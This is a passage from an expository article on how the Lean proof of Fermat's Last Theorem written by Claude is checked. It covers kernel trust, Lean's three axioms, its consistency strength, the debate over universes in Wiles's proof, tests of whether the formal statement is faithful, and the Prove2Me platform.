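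The kernel therefore works with an approximation, and sometimes it rejects a term that the rules allow. It may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The author can often get around this by including B as an intermediate step in the proof. A very deep calculation can also exceed a kernel's limit on nested calls. Carneiro's kernel allows 1,000, which is enough for all of Mathlib. These mistaken rejections take authors some time to work around, but they do not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

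### Why checking is easier than searching

The kernel has a much easier task than Claude had, because the term already contains the result of every decision the author made. The kernel applies the rule that matches each part of the term, such as a function or an application. To prove `swap`, someone had to think of using `And.intro` and taking the right half of h first, whereas the kernel only had to compare a few types. The difference grows quickly with the length of the proof. If there are a hundred plausible lemmas at each of twenty steps, an author faces 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, while the kernel follows only one. Checking resembles a search only when the kernel chooses what to unfold.

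The Mathlib library has taken more than eight years to write, but a kernel can check all of it in minutes. In November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many kernels on the same tests, listed a time of 33.7 minutes for Lean's official kernel and 16 minutes for nanoda, a kernel written in Rust.

A program that only has to check proofs, not find them, can be short. nanoda, a complete kernel, has fewer than 5,000 lines, while the Lean proof has about 13 million. An experienced programmer can read all of nanoda and form an opinion on whether it is correct, which nobody could do for the proof.

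### What has to be trusted

The tools that help produce a proof term do not need to be trusted. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that Lean runs scripts and tactics to produce an explicit term and then passes it to the kernel, so the soundness of the result does not depend on the tactics. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, adds in its chapter *Trust* that a tactic can be arbitrarily complex without enlarging the trusted base. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of a software verification project, points out that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

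The kernel checks a proof written by an AI just as it checks one produced by a tactic. If Claude misstates a lemma or covers a gap with something that merely looks right, the resulting term does not have the required type, and the kernel rejects it. One can therefore establish whether a Lean proof is valid without knowing how Claude works or how reliable it is. It is hard to judge a proof in ordinary prose so independently of its author, because a persuasive author can get a bad step past an expert, as Wiles at first did unintentionally with Katz.

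Some things remain in the trusted base. *Trust* lists these for a proof that someone exports from Lean and checks with a separate kernel:

- Lean's logic has to be sound.
- The programmers of the kernel have to have implemented the logic correctly.
- The compiler or interpreter for the kernel's programming language has to work, and usually also a library for arithmetic with large numbers.
- The hardware and the operating system must not corrupt the result.

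Running several kernels written in different languages makes the middle two items less of a worry, because an invalid proof would pass all of them only if they shared a fault that let it through. Kernels have bugs, and using several protects against many of them.

The term also has to reach the kernel. Lean allows users to write programs that run inside it and change its state. Carneiro notes that such a program can, by mistake or on purpose, bypass the kernel and add a theorem to the environment without any check. Lean can therefore process a file without an error message even if the kernel hasn't checked every theorem in it. To guard against this, one can export the finished terms from Lean and run all of them through a kernel again from the beginning, as people did for the Lean proof with the comparator and nanoda. After that, one no longer has to trust the elaborator or any other part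 of Lean outside the kernel.

Authors can also choose to rely on software beyond the kernel. The `native_decide` tactic settles a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster but makes the result depend on Lean's compiler. Lean records each use as an extra axiom, so readers can see it.

### What the kernel does not check

The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* name one thing that a proof assistant cannot guarantee: that the statement means what the mathematician meant. Lean's conventions for arithmetic show how the two can come apart. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. Lean's developers chose this because it spares authors from proving at every step that a denominator is not zero. But someone who does not know the convention would take the following theorem to be false:

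```lean
theorem odd_looking : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

Lean's kernel accepts a proof that some natural number stays the same when one subtracts 1. The proof gives the number 0 and leaves the rest to computation. It is correct because Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 0 − 1 = 0.

A mistake in the hypotheses can make a theorem trivial to prove. Suppose someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents that are greater than 2 and, through a typing error, also less than 2. No such exponents exist, so the statement would have a one-line proof, and the kernel would accept it.

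Definitions raise the same problem. If an author defined "modular" so that every elliptic curve is modular, the kernel would accept the theorem that all semistable curves are modular, but the theorem would be trivially true. This is less of a danger for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because its statement mentions only natural numbers, addition, powers and order. Elliptic curves, modular forms and Hecke algebras occur only inside the proof. If Claude had defined one of them in an unusual way, either the later steps would still work with that definition and the final theorem would still be proved, or they would fail and the kernel would reject them. But a reader who wants to use the modularity theorem from the Lean proof elsewhere does have to check how the proof defines "modular".

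The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is clear, short or interesting. Under a rule of Lean's logic called proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal. If someone found the proof Fermat claimed to have and formalized it on one page, Lean would treat it as equal to the 13-million-line proof. Human readers such as Faltings and Lenstra improved the 1995 proof as well as accepting it, whereas the kernel only accepts a proof or reports an error.

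### The written theory and the effort to verify a kernel

All of this assumes that the rules are sound, meaning that nobody can use them to build a term of type False. Lean's rules existed only as a computer program until April 2019, when Mario Carneiro set out the complete system on paper in his master's thesis. He announced the thesis on the Lean community's forum in *Type theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019). People can now compare a kernel with the written rules instead of only with another kernel.

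The thesis also argues that Lean's logic is consistent. Carneiro interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of its set. The type False becomes the empty set, so no term can have that type. This construction needs slightly more than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It assumes that for every number n there are n inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Most mathematicians never need these cardinals, but set theorists consider the assumption mild.

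A consistent theory can still prove false statements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of adding to ZFC the statement that ZFC is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is consistent if ZFC is, but a proof in it would hardly convince anyone. The paper therefore goes beyond consistency and shows that Lean's theory proves exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. It illustrates this with the twin prime conjecture, but Fermat's Last Theorem can also be expressed in this language. Someone who accepts those axioms of set theory and is satisfied that Lean's theory proves Fermat's Last Theorem should therefore accept the theorem.

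These results are about the rules on paper. To connect them to a program, Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a kernel for the current version, Lean 4, in Lean itself. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so one can state in Lean what the program should do and prove that it does it. Carneiro has done much of this, proving that the four central functions of the type checker meet their specifications. These include the functions that infer the type of a term and test whether two expressions are definitionally equal. For instance, if the equality test returns "true", the two expressions are equal under the written rules. A failed attempt at one of these proofs led him to a soundness bug in Lean, which has since been fixed.

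Several parts are still missing. The finished proofs apply to checking a term in a fixed environment. Carneiro has not yet verified the function that adds new declarations, and a kernel is unusable without it. The proofs also do not cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define the natural numbers and most other objects. They depend on unique typing, the property that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal.

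Carneiro's 2019 thesis gives a proof of unique typing that relies on a false lemma. The proof sorts derivations into levels. According to the lemma, substituting a term of level j into a term of level i gives a result whose level is the larger of i and j, but the level can be as high as i + j, so the induction fails. Carneiro still believes unique typing holds but now lists it as a conjecture. Lean's consistency does not depend on it, because the model can be constructed in other ways. The thesis also predates Lean 4. Its soundness argument does not apply directly to the Lean 4 kernel, which has additional features, although later work covers some of them.

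Lean4Lean is already usable as a program. It rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 143 of 150 valid ones in the Lean Kernel Arena tests of November 2026. It also checked Mathlib in 40.3 minutes, about 20 percent slower than the official kernel. But it is less useful than nanoda as an independent check, because Carneiro followed the official kernel's code closely and probably copied some of its bugs.

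Even a finished Lean4Lean could not prove that Lean is consistent without further assumptions, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro aims to prove that the program follows Lean's rules and that those rules are consistent if inaccessible cardinals exist.

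## The three axioms the proof relies on

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the company's announcement, includes a comment by Buzzard that the Lean proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for this one the list has three entries. In Lean's notation, adapted slightly from the Lean Language Reference, they are:

```lean
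propext {p q : Prop} : (p ↔ q) → p = q

Classical.choice {T : Sort u} : Nonempty T → T

Quot.sound {T : Sort u} {r : T → T → Prop} {x y : T} :
  r x y → Quot.mk r x = Quot.mk r y
```

Lean works out the arguments in braces by itself. `Sort u` stands for `Prop` or any of the levels of types above it.

Under the axiom `propext` (propositional extensionality), two propositions that imply each other are equal. Mathematicians rely on this whenever they replace a condition with an equivalent one. For a whole number n, "n is even" and "n² is even" are equivalent, so an author can replace one with the other anywhere inside a longer statement. Lean's automatic tactics make such replacements constantly, so even very simple results can depend on the axiom. Colboubrani (2025) collected small examples on the Lean community's forum. The theorem 1 + 1 = 2 needs no axioms if it is proved with `rfl`, but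 it depends on `propext` if it is proved with the tactic `norm_num`.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, with no indication of which one. Suppose a function f takes every value y at least once. Defining an inverse requires picking some x with f(x) = y for each y, and the axiom does this for all y at once. Within a proof, one can say "let x be a solution" without the axiom, as long as the goal is a proposition and not an object that depends on x. Course notes from the Lean Forward project derive the usual axiom of choice from `Classical.choice`: if for every a there is a b with r(a, b), then there is a function f with r(a, f(a)) for every a. No program can compute an element chosen by `Classical.choice`, so Lean requires users to mark definitions that rely on it this way as "noncomputable".

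`Quot.sound` is used to treat different objects as the same. Given a relation r on a type, Lean forms a new type, the quotient, in which `Quot.mk r x` is the class of x. The axiom guarantees that related elements have equal classes. Mathlib constructs the real numbers this way, from sequences of rational numbers whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other. Two sequences are related if their difference tends to zero. For example, the sequences 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … and 1, 1, 1, … are related, so they give the same real number. The axiom also yields function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they have the same value at every input.

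### How the axioms yield the law of excluded middle

The law of excluded middle is the principle that every proposition p is either true or false, or p ∨ ¬p in symbols. Lean's basic rules do not include it. Under those rules, a proof of "p or q" consists of a proof of p or a proof of q, and nobody has a proof of p or of "not p" when p is an unsolved problem. Lean's library instead derives the law from the axioms using Diaconescu's theorem. Stephen Diehl's *Diaconescu's Theorem* explains the Lean code.

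1. Given p, define two conditions on a proposition x. Let U(x) be "x = True, or p" and let V(x) be "x = False, or p".
2. True satisfies U and False satisfies V, so each condition has at least one solution. Use choice to pick a solution u of U and a solution v of V.
3. By definition, u = True or p holds, and v = False or p holds. So either p holds, or u is True and v is False, and then u ≠ v.
4. Now suppose that p is true. Then every x satisfies both conditions, so U(x) and V(x) are equivalent for every x. By `propext` they are equal, and by function extensionality U and V are the same condition. Choice, given the same condition twice, returns the same element, so u = v.
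5. It follows that if u ≠ v, then p is false. Together with step 3 this gives "p or not p".

Step 4 works because choice is a function, so it returns equal results for equal inputs. Its input also includes a proof that a solution exists. The two proofs in step 2 were different, but proof irrelevance makes them count as equal.

This version uses all three axioms, including `Quot.sound`, which it needs for function extensionality. Carneiro (2020) posted a shorter version that compares pairs of propositions instead of conditions and needs only choice and `propext`.

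Fermat's Last Theorem is a negative statement, so proving it by deriving False from a supposed solution does not in itself require excluded middle. The steps of the derivation use the law freely, however. Wiles treats curves with an irreducible mod 3 representation separately from the others, and assumes that every curve falls into one group or the other. In Lean, the tactic `by_cases` splits a proof into cases this way, and according to the Lean Language Reference it relies on excluded middle.

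### Assumptions that are not on the list

Someone who accepts the three axioms must also accept the rules of Lean's type theory, which are not listed as axioms. Two of these rules are strong assumptions.

Lean allows authors to introduce inductive types. When an author declares the natural numbers in this way, Lean adds a rule for reasoning about them that contains the principle of mathematical induction. Induction therefore comes with the definition, whereas Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, has a separate induction axiom for each formula. A remark in a forum thread by Huỳnh (2021) describes the command `inductive` as a controlled way of adding new constants and axioms to the system.

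The other rule provides an infinite hierarchy of universes. `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on. A type of all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Each universe is closed under the usual constructions, so a function type built from two members of `Type` is also a member of `Type`.

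Carneiro (2024) expects Lean to have the same consistency strength with or without the three axioms, though he has not proved it. In the forum thread *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, the logician James Hanson (2025) notes that Lean would report no axioms for a suitably constructive proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A short list of axioms is therefore no evidence that a proof makes weak assumptions.

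### Printing the axioms of a theorem

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists all the axioms the proof relies on. Lean finds them by going through the proof and every theorem it depends on.

The marks in Lean's editor give less information. A blue double check mark next to a theorem means that the kernel has accepted its proof, taking everything declared earlier as given. The mark does not appear if the proof itself contains `sorry`, but it does appear if the proof uses a lemma whose proof contains `sorry`, as Lean's guide to validating proofs warns. A mark beside the last of the 29,511 theorems would therefore not show that the theorems it depends on are fully proved.

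Besides the three usual axioms, the output can contain the following:

- `sorryAx` means that the theorem, or something it depends on, has an unfinished proof. This axiom supplies a term of any type whatsoever, including False.
- An unfamiliar name usually belongs to an axiom that the author declared. If Claude had simply assumed the Langlands–Tunnell theorem in this way, its name would be on the list, and the proof would be only as good as that assumption. An author can also make the assumption a hypothesis of the final theorem. The command then does not list it, but a reader can see it in the statement.
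- `Lean.trustCompiler` means that some step relies on compiled code.

Anthropic reports that the Lean proof relies on only the three usual axioms, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The Next Web also reports that Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself.

Using compiled code to settle a calculation in a proof is called native evaluation, and it is usually done with the tactic `native_decide`. Many library functions have a fast replacement that the compiler uses instead of the logical definition. The result is reliable only if the two versions agree, which the kernel does not check. Separate checkers cannot confirm such a proof either, since they have no access to the compiler.

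In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a disagreement of this kind to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an error in a low-level function that extracts part of a text. The researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. They asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position in the text "a truly marvelous proof". Under the logical definition, the result is the empty text, since there is nothing at that position, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Ordinary evaluation gave the first result and native evaluation gave the second, so Lean could derive that the empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which one can prove anything.

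The editor showed blue check marks next to this theorem, but the axiom report listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the usual three axioms. `native_decide` had added it. Searching the report for `Lean.trustCompiler` would miss this axiom, so it is safer to check every entry other than the usual three.

The kernel worked correctly when it confirmed that False follows from the false axiom it was given. A soundness bug in the kernel would let it accept a proof of False without such an axiom. The error affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Claude's proof could not have relied on this error because it does not use native evaluation.

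### How strong Lean's logic is

Mathematicians usually measure foundations against ZFC. Carneiro's consistency proof covers the three axioms as well, and it assumes ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for every number n. In the abstract of his thesis, which Broekhoff reproduces, he calls this result optimal because one can also build models of set theory inside Lean.

To model Lean in set theory, Carneiro interprets `Type` as the collection of all sets that one can build from the empty set in fewer than κ stages, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal. Each higher universe needs a larger inaccessible cardinal. To model set theory in Lean, Bresolin and Mamino use a construction that Benjamin Werner published in 1997, which defines sets as an inductive type. A set consists of a type A and a function that assigns an already constructed set to each element of A. Two sets are equal if every member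 of each equals some member of the other. If A ranges over `Type`, the resulting sets satisfy the axioms of ZFC. If A ranges over `Type 1`, they also include one inaccessible cardinal, and each further universe adds another.

Lean can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot do unless it is inconsistent. Consistency can be expressed as a statement about natural numbers, so Lean's theory is strictly stronger than ZFC even for such statements. Carneiro points out that the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC leaves open, is also open in Lean.

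The need for inaccessible cardinals comes from Lean's universes, which `#print axioms` does not list, and not from the three axioms. In Carneiro's model, a true proposition is a fixed one-element set and a false one is the empty set, so equivalent propositions are equal. Related elements have the same equivalence class by ordinary set theory, and choice is already an axiom of ZFC.

To trust Lean's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, however, one only has to believe that Lean's theory is consistent, not that inaccessible cardinals exist. If the theorem were false, there would be numbers a, b, c and n that violate it, and one could confirm in Lean by calculation that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Combined with the Lean proof, this would give a proof of False. So if nobody can prove False in Lean, there is no counterexample. Bresolin and Mamino are right that a consistent theory can prove false statements, but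 it cannot prove one that a single finite calculation would refute. Their example, the twin prime conjecture, cannot be refuted this way, because no finite calculation could show that the twin primes run out.

### Does Wiles's proof need universes?

Taylor and Wiles did not say which axioms they were using. Number theorists rarely do, though most would say "ZFC" if asked. For the 1995 proof, this answer led to a long dispute about the methods of Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s.

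Grothendieck studied a geometric object through a category of structures attached to it, and then formed further categories from such categories. Many of these categories are too large to be sets in ZFC. He therefore assumed that every set belongs to a universe, an uncountable set closed under the usual operations. If x is an element of a universe, then so are the set of all subsets of x and the range of any function from x into the universe. A set with these properties exists only if there is an inaccessible cardinal. A Grothendieck universe is the same kind of set that Carneiro uses to interpret `Type`.

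In *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?* (2010), the philosopher of mathematics Colin McLarty traces a chain of citations from Wiles's proof to universes. Wiles said the turning point of the proof came when he learned that two of his invariants were equal by Grothendieck's duality theory. For the details he cites a 1977 paper by Mazur, which cites a treatise by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné instead of giving complete proofs. That treatise uses categories of functors between categories that are too large to be sets. McLarty concludes that the published proof uses universes "in fact", but he does not think it needs them "in principle", and he says that experts know how to avoid them in any given application.

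Number theorists have objected strongly even to the first half of this conclusion. Friedman (1999), in *report from expert*, passed on an anonymous specialist's view that Wiles's references had "absolutely no trace back" to universes. Another number theorist, quoted in the mailing-list post *FLT and ZFC, again*, replied that a proof does not depend on universes just because it uses a cohomology theory. In Hanson's thread, Buzzard calls the claim an incorrect rumour. Wiles uses étale cohomology, and Grothendieck's original account of it assumes universes. But according to Buzzard, Pierre Deligne later redid the theory without them in SGA 4½, as did several textbooks.

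McLarty, however, notes that Deligne's volume refers back to the older account for the proofs of some necessary theorems, although Deligne regards universes as a convenience that can be eliminated. Buzzard's reply also does not fully address McLarty's example, which concerns duality theory rather than étale cohomology. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a proof to "use" an assumption. McLarty counts the assumptions in every proof that Wiles cites, directly or indirectly, while Buzzard counts only what the argument requires. They agree that the theorem does not depend on inaccessible cardinals.

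McLarty's *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* (2011) later strengthened this point by recovering Grothendieck's general theorems in a system far weaker than ZFC. Finite order arithmetic deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on up to any finite level. Wheeler's *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) explains the strategy. ZFC has an axiom of replacement, by which the values of a function on a set form a set, and a universe that satisfies this axiom has to be enormous. McLarty does without replacement, so a much smaller collection can serve as a universe. His handbook chapter *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2024) calls the old problem "moot now".

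### Could much weaker arithmetic be enough?

Peano arithmetic describes only the natural numbers, with addition, multiplication and induction, and has no sets. It can handle rational numbers, polynomials and algebraic numbers by encoding them as natural numbers, but it cannot represent arbitrary real or p-adic numbers. McLarty's 2010 paper estimates that one could rewrite Wiles's proof by routine means to use only seven or eight levels of sets above the natural numbers, though the proof would be much less organized. Removing those levels too would take new mathematics.

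The logician Angus Macintyre has proposed a way to prove the theorem in Peano arithmetic. The real, complex and p-adic numbers enter Wiles's proof as completions of simpler systems, and he wants to replace them with finite approximations that Peano arithmetic can describe. Known results provide some of these approximations, but others need numerical bounds that nobody has found. Ribet's part of the argument raises a similar difficulty because it uses the group of all symmetries of the algebraic numbers. Peano arithmetic can approximate the individual elements of this group but cannot define them. In his chapter, McLarty considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that Peano arithmetic proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has shown that it does.

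Harvey Friedman goes further and conjectures that a small fragment of Peano arithmetic, with exponentiation but with induction only for very simple formulas, can prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement is about finite objects. This makes Wiles's paper a natural test case. Macintyre sees little evidence for the conjecture in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if the conjecture holds there, it might disappoint people who hope for something like Fermat's lost proof. Chow points out in the same thread that a proof built from Macintyre's approximations would hardly be "elementary" in the ordinary sense.

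The Lean proof does not settle any of these questions. Carneiro once wrote a program that counted the universes a Lean proof uses, and Buzzard remembers it reporting `Type 4` for a trivial fact about finite sets. Such a count gives only an upper limit on what a theorem needs. A better estimate would require interpreting `Type` as some smaller set and checking that the proof never uses a property this set lacks, which is hard because even the definition of a group in Lean involves a function into `Type`. The form of the theorem does not guarantee a proof in ZFC either. The consistency of ZFC is, like Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim that every natural number passes a certain mechanical test, and ZFC cannot prove it. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Carneiro discussed developing a tool that would check automatically whether a Lean proof also works in ZFC.

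Buzzard's phrase "the axioms of mathematics" is therefore not literally correct if it means ZFC. He knew this. When Carneiro joked in 2025 that there was no longer any point showing that a Lean proof could avoid universes, Buzzard answered, "I'm putting them back in!" He meant his own project, but the same holds for Claude's proof, which uses the same type theory. The phrase is accurate in the looser sense that the Lean proof does not assume any theorem of number theory, not even those that Wiles's referees took on trust. But because the proof is not a machine-checked derivation from ZFC alone, someone who wants to rely on nothing stronger than ZFC still needs McLarty's analysis, or the judgment of number theorists, to know that the universes are not needed.

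## How the statement and the 13 million lines were checked

Someone who accepts Lean's type theory still has to know which theorem Lean verified. For the Lean proof, that means reading a few lines. Programs can check the rest, and Anthropic ran a series of them between 18 August 2026, the morning after Claude finished, and the release on 4 September.

### What the statement says

Mathlib states Fermat's Last Theorem, without a proof, in three definitions:

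```lean
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n

def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n
```

A semiring is a number system in which one can add and multiply by the usual rules but cannot always subtract. The natural numbers, written ℕ, are an example. The first definition gives the meaning of the theorem in any such system for a single exponent n. The second applies it to the natural numbers, and the third requires it for every n from 3 upwards. Substituting the first two into the third gives

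∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The unfolding can go further. The sign ≠ means that equality implies False. Lean defines multiplication and powers of natural numbers by pairs of equations, just as it defines addition:

a · 0 = 0 and a · suc n = a · n + a
a⁰ = 1 and a^(suc n) = aⁿ · a

By these rules a³ is 1 · a · a · a. At the bottom there is only equality, a little logic and counting.

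Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers and exponents greater than 2. Since ℕ includes 0, Mathlib's statement adds the conditions a ≠ 0, b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 0. Without them it would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Its condition n ≥ 3 is equivalent to n > 2 for whole numbers. Buzzard's project at Imperial College also states the theorem using Lean's separate type of positive integers and derives that version from Mathlib's.

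A reader who is still unsure can test the definition on cases with known answers. Mathlib contains several such tests, listed by name in the *Documentation Verification Report*, an index of the library. The statement holds for exponent 0, because the left side is always 2 while the right side is always 1. It fails for exponent 1, since 1 + 1 = 2, and for exponent 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². A definition that was trivially true would probably not fail in exactly these two cases. According to the copy of Mathlib's documentation at HepLean, a physics library, the general statement is also false for real numbers and exponent 3, because 1³ + 1³ = (∛2)³.

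Other lemmas show that, for a given exponent, it makes no difference whether a, b and c are natural numbers, integers or rational numbers. Multiplying a solution in fractions by a common denominator gives a solution in integers. To turn that into a solution in natural numbers, one can move the negative terms to the other side if the exponent is odd, or drop the minus signs if it is even.

People have also been using the definition for some time. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* credits Mathlib's proof for exponent 3 to a team at a conference in Luminy in March 2024. It also lists a theorem that `FermatLastTheorem` holds if `FermatLastTheoremFor p` holds for every prime p ≥ 5.

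### Statements that only look right

Lean turns the text of a statement into a term, and users can change how it does this. In 2023, Jireh Loreaux posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, a forum thread started by Ericson (2023). Above the theorem, he placed a declaration that makes Lean read every power of a natural number as 1, so the theorem has its usual wording but means 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Loreaux joked that he had hidden the declaration somewhere in 500 files of code.

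Kyle Miller's version redefines the command `theorem`. Whenever someone states a theorem called `FLT` in the usual form, Lean instead records the proposition `True`, which has a one-word proof. The command `#print axioms` then reports that `FLT` depends on no axioms.

Oliver Nash contributed a line that seems to refute the theorem:

```lean
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
```

The two sides of the supposed solution are 1728 and 1729, but subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1728 − 1729 = 0. Mathlib's statement avoids the problem because it contains no subtraction.

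The statement and the list of axioms both have to be checked, because Miller's joke has the wrong statement but no suspect axioms, while the bogus proof by Trail of Bits has the right statement but uses an extra axiom. Both checks also have to examine the finished terms, since someone reading the source text could miss one line among 13 million.

### Why definitions inside the proof cannot weaken the statement

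The statement uses only a handful of definitions, but the proof uses thousands, and Claude wrote most of the ones that Mathlib lacked. A definition in Lean is an abbreviation, so in principle one could replace every defined name in the proof with what it stands for and get a much longer proof of the same statement.

If the definition of "modular" had been too loose, Claude would have had no modular form whose level it could lower, and if the definition had been too strict, Wiles's theorem would have been impossible to prove.

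Some of Claude's definitions are narrower than the textbook ones. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published with the proof, Claude notes that it defines semistability and modularity as properties of a chosen equation rather than of the curve itself. This matters because a curve has many equations. For instance, y² = x³ − x and y² = x³ − 81x describe the same curve over the rational numbers, since replacing x by x/9 and y by y/27 turns the first into the second. Modulo 3, the right side of the first equation has three different roots. The second equation becomes y² = x³, with a triple root, so the curve appears to have bad reduction of the worst kind.

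The project's documentation therefore warns that none of the named results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, however, only requires the definition to fit the one equation Frey wrote down.

### When statements are harder to audit

Most formal statements are much harder to compare with their sources. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, by Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), tests Lean as a judge of mathematical reasoning in ordinary language. It contains an audit of 314 formal statements that Lean had accepted as proved. An automated check first sorted them by evaluating their arithmetic over the rational numbers:

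| Kind of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| A true arithmetic identity | 40.1% |
| A true statement about divisors or with "for all" or "there is" | 33.4% |
| Trivial, of the form X = X | 22.9% |
| False over the rational numbers | 2.5% |

Lean can prove something in the last group because the formal statement may be about other numbers. In ℕ, for example, 7/2 equals 3.

One annotator then compared 45 of the statements, chosen from the different groups, with the original problems. All six arithmetic identities in the sample were faithful, meaning that they captured the problem, but none of the six statements from the second group were. These tended to assert only a true side fact or that something exists. For a problem that asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 126, such a statement might assert only that some number divides both. The trivial statements were not faithful either. After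 weighting each group by its size, Bourigault and colleagues estimate that about 43 percent of the proved statements are faithful.

The figure is rough, since six out of six is compatible with a true rate of little more than half, and none out of six with a rate above 40 percent. It also comes from one method on one kind of problem. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system that formalizes whole research papers, reports a much higher rate. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared the system's output for 20 papers with the originals and judged 473 of 494 statements faithful, or 95.7 percent. The other 21 statements, spread over seven papers, all had complete proofs without `sorry`.

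These two audits differ in too many ways to show a trend. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives a closer comparison, using Lean translations of 227 university-level statements. A translation meets its main criterion if it compiles and two language models from different families classify it as faithful. On a random sample, this criterion agreed with the majority of human judges in 91.5 percent of cases, and most of its mistakes were rejections of faithful translations. One system's translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements but met the full criterion for only 57.7 percent.

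When GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, graded translations by itself, it accepted 83 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra, 83 percent of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 21 percent of its own, which were made in a single attempt. A review of 54 rejections for the two newer models found only four real translation errors. Models have clearly become better at translating, and much of the remaining gap comes from errors in the judging.

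Even at *Paper2Lean*'s low error rate, more than a thousand of the Lean proof's 29,511 theorems would differ in meaning from what their author intended. That many errors would be unacceptable in a library where people look up individual theorems, but they are acceptable in a proof of one final statement if the argument still holds. According to the project's documentation, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics".

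*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that separately checks whether a formal statement matches the paper and whether Lean has proved it. A language model judges the match. An ordinary program checks whether Lean has proved the theorem by searching everything it depends on for the axiom behind `sorry`. The model is not given the program's result, so its mistakes can mislabel a statement but cannot cause an unproved theorem to be reported as proved.

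### One card at a time

Claude wrote the proof on the Prove2Me platform (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The platform stores each theorem as a card with a description in ordinary language, a list of imports and a formal statement that ends in `sorry`. To prove the statement, an agent submits a separate file containing a theorem named `solution`. The server compiles this file and checks that the type of `solution` is exactly the statement on the card, and that the file contains no `sorry` or new axioms. An agent can also disprove the statement by submitting a proof of its negation. Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform.

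A proof may import other cards, even ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang published in 2019. It concerns the n-dimensional cube, which has 2ⁿ corners. If one selects 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of them, just over half, then some selected corner has edges to at least √n other selected corners. The proof imports three main lemmas:

- A certain matrix that describes the edges of the cube, with entries 0, 1 and −1, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
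- If one keeps only m rows and the same m columns of a symmetric N × N matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- In any selection of corners, some corner has at least as many edges to the others as the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix.

Here N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The 2ⁿ⁻¹th eigenvalue of the cube's matrix is √n, and the theorem follows. The server can accept this argument before anyone has proved the lemmas, because it checks only that the lemmas imply the theorem. Once the lemmas have proofs, the platform marks the theorem "Proved".

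This let many agents work in parallel without compiling each other's proofs, but no kernel had yet checked the whole argument. The "Proved" mark on the final card depended on the platform's record of which cards import which. If cards A and B import each other, each proof could be correct given the other, but the argument is circular and proves neither theorem. The platform should leave both cards open, because it marks a theorem "Proved" only after everything that theorem imports has been marked. However, this rule is part of an ordinary database, and the kernel does not enforce it.

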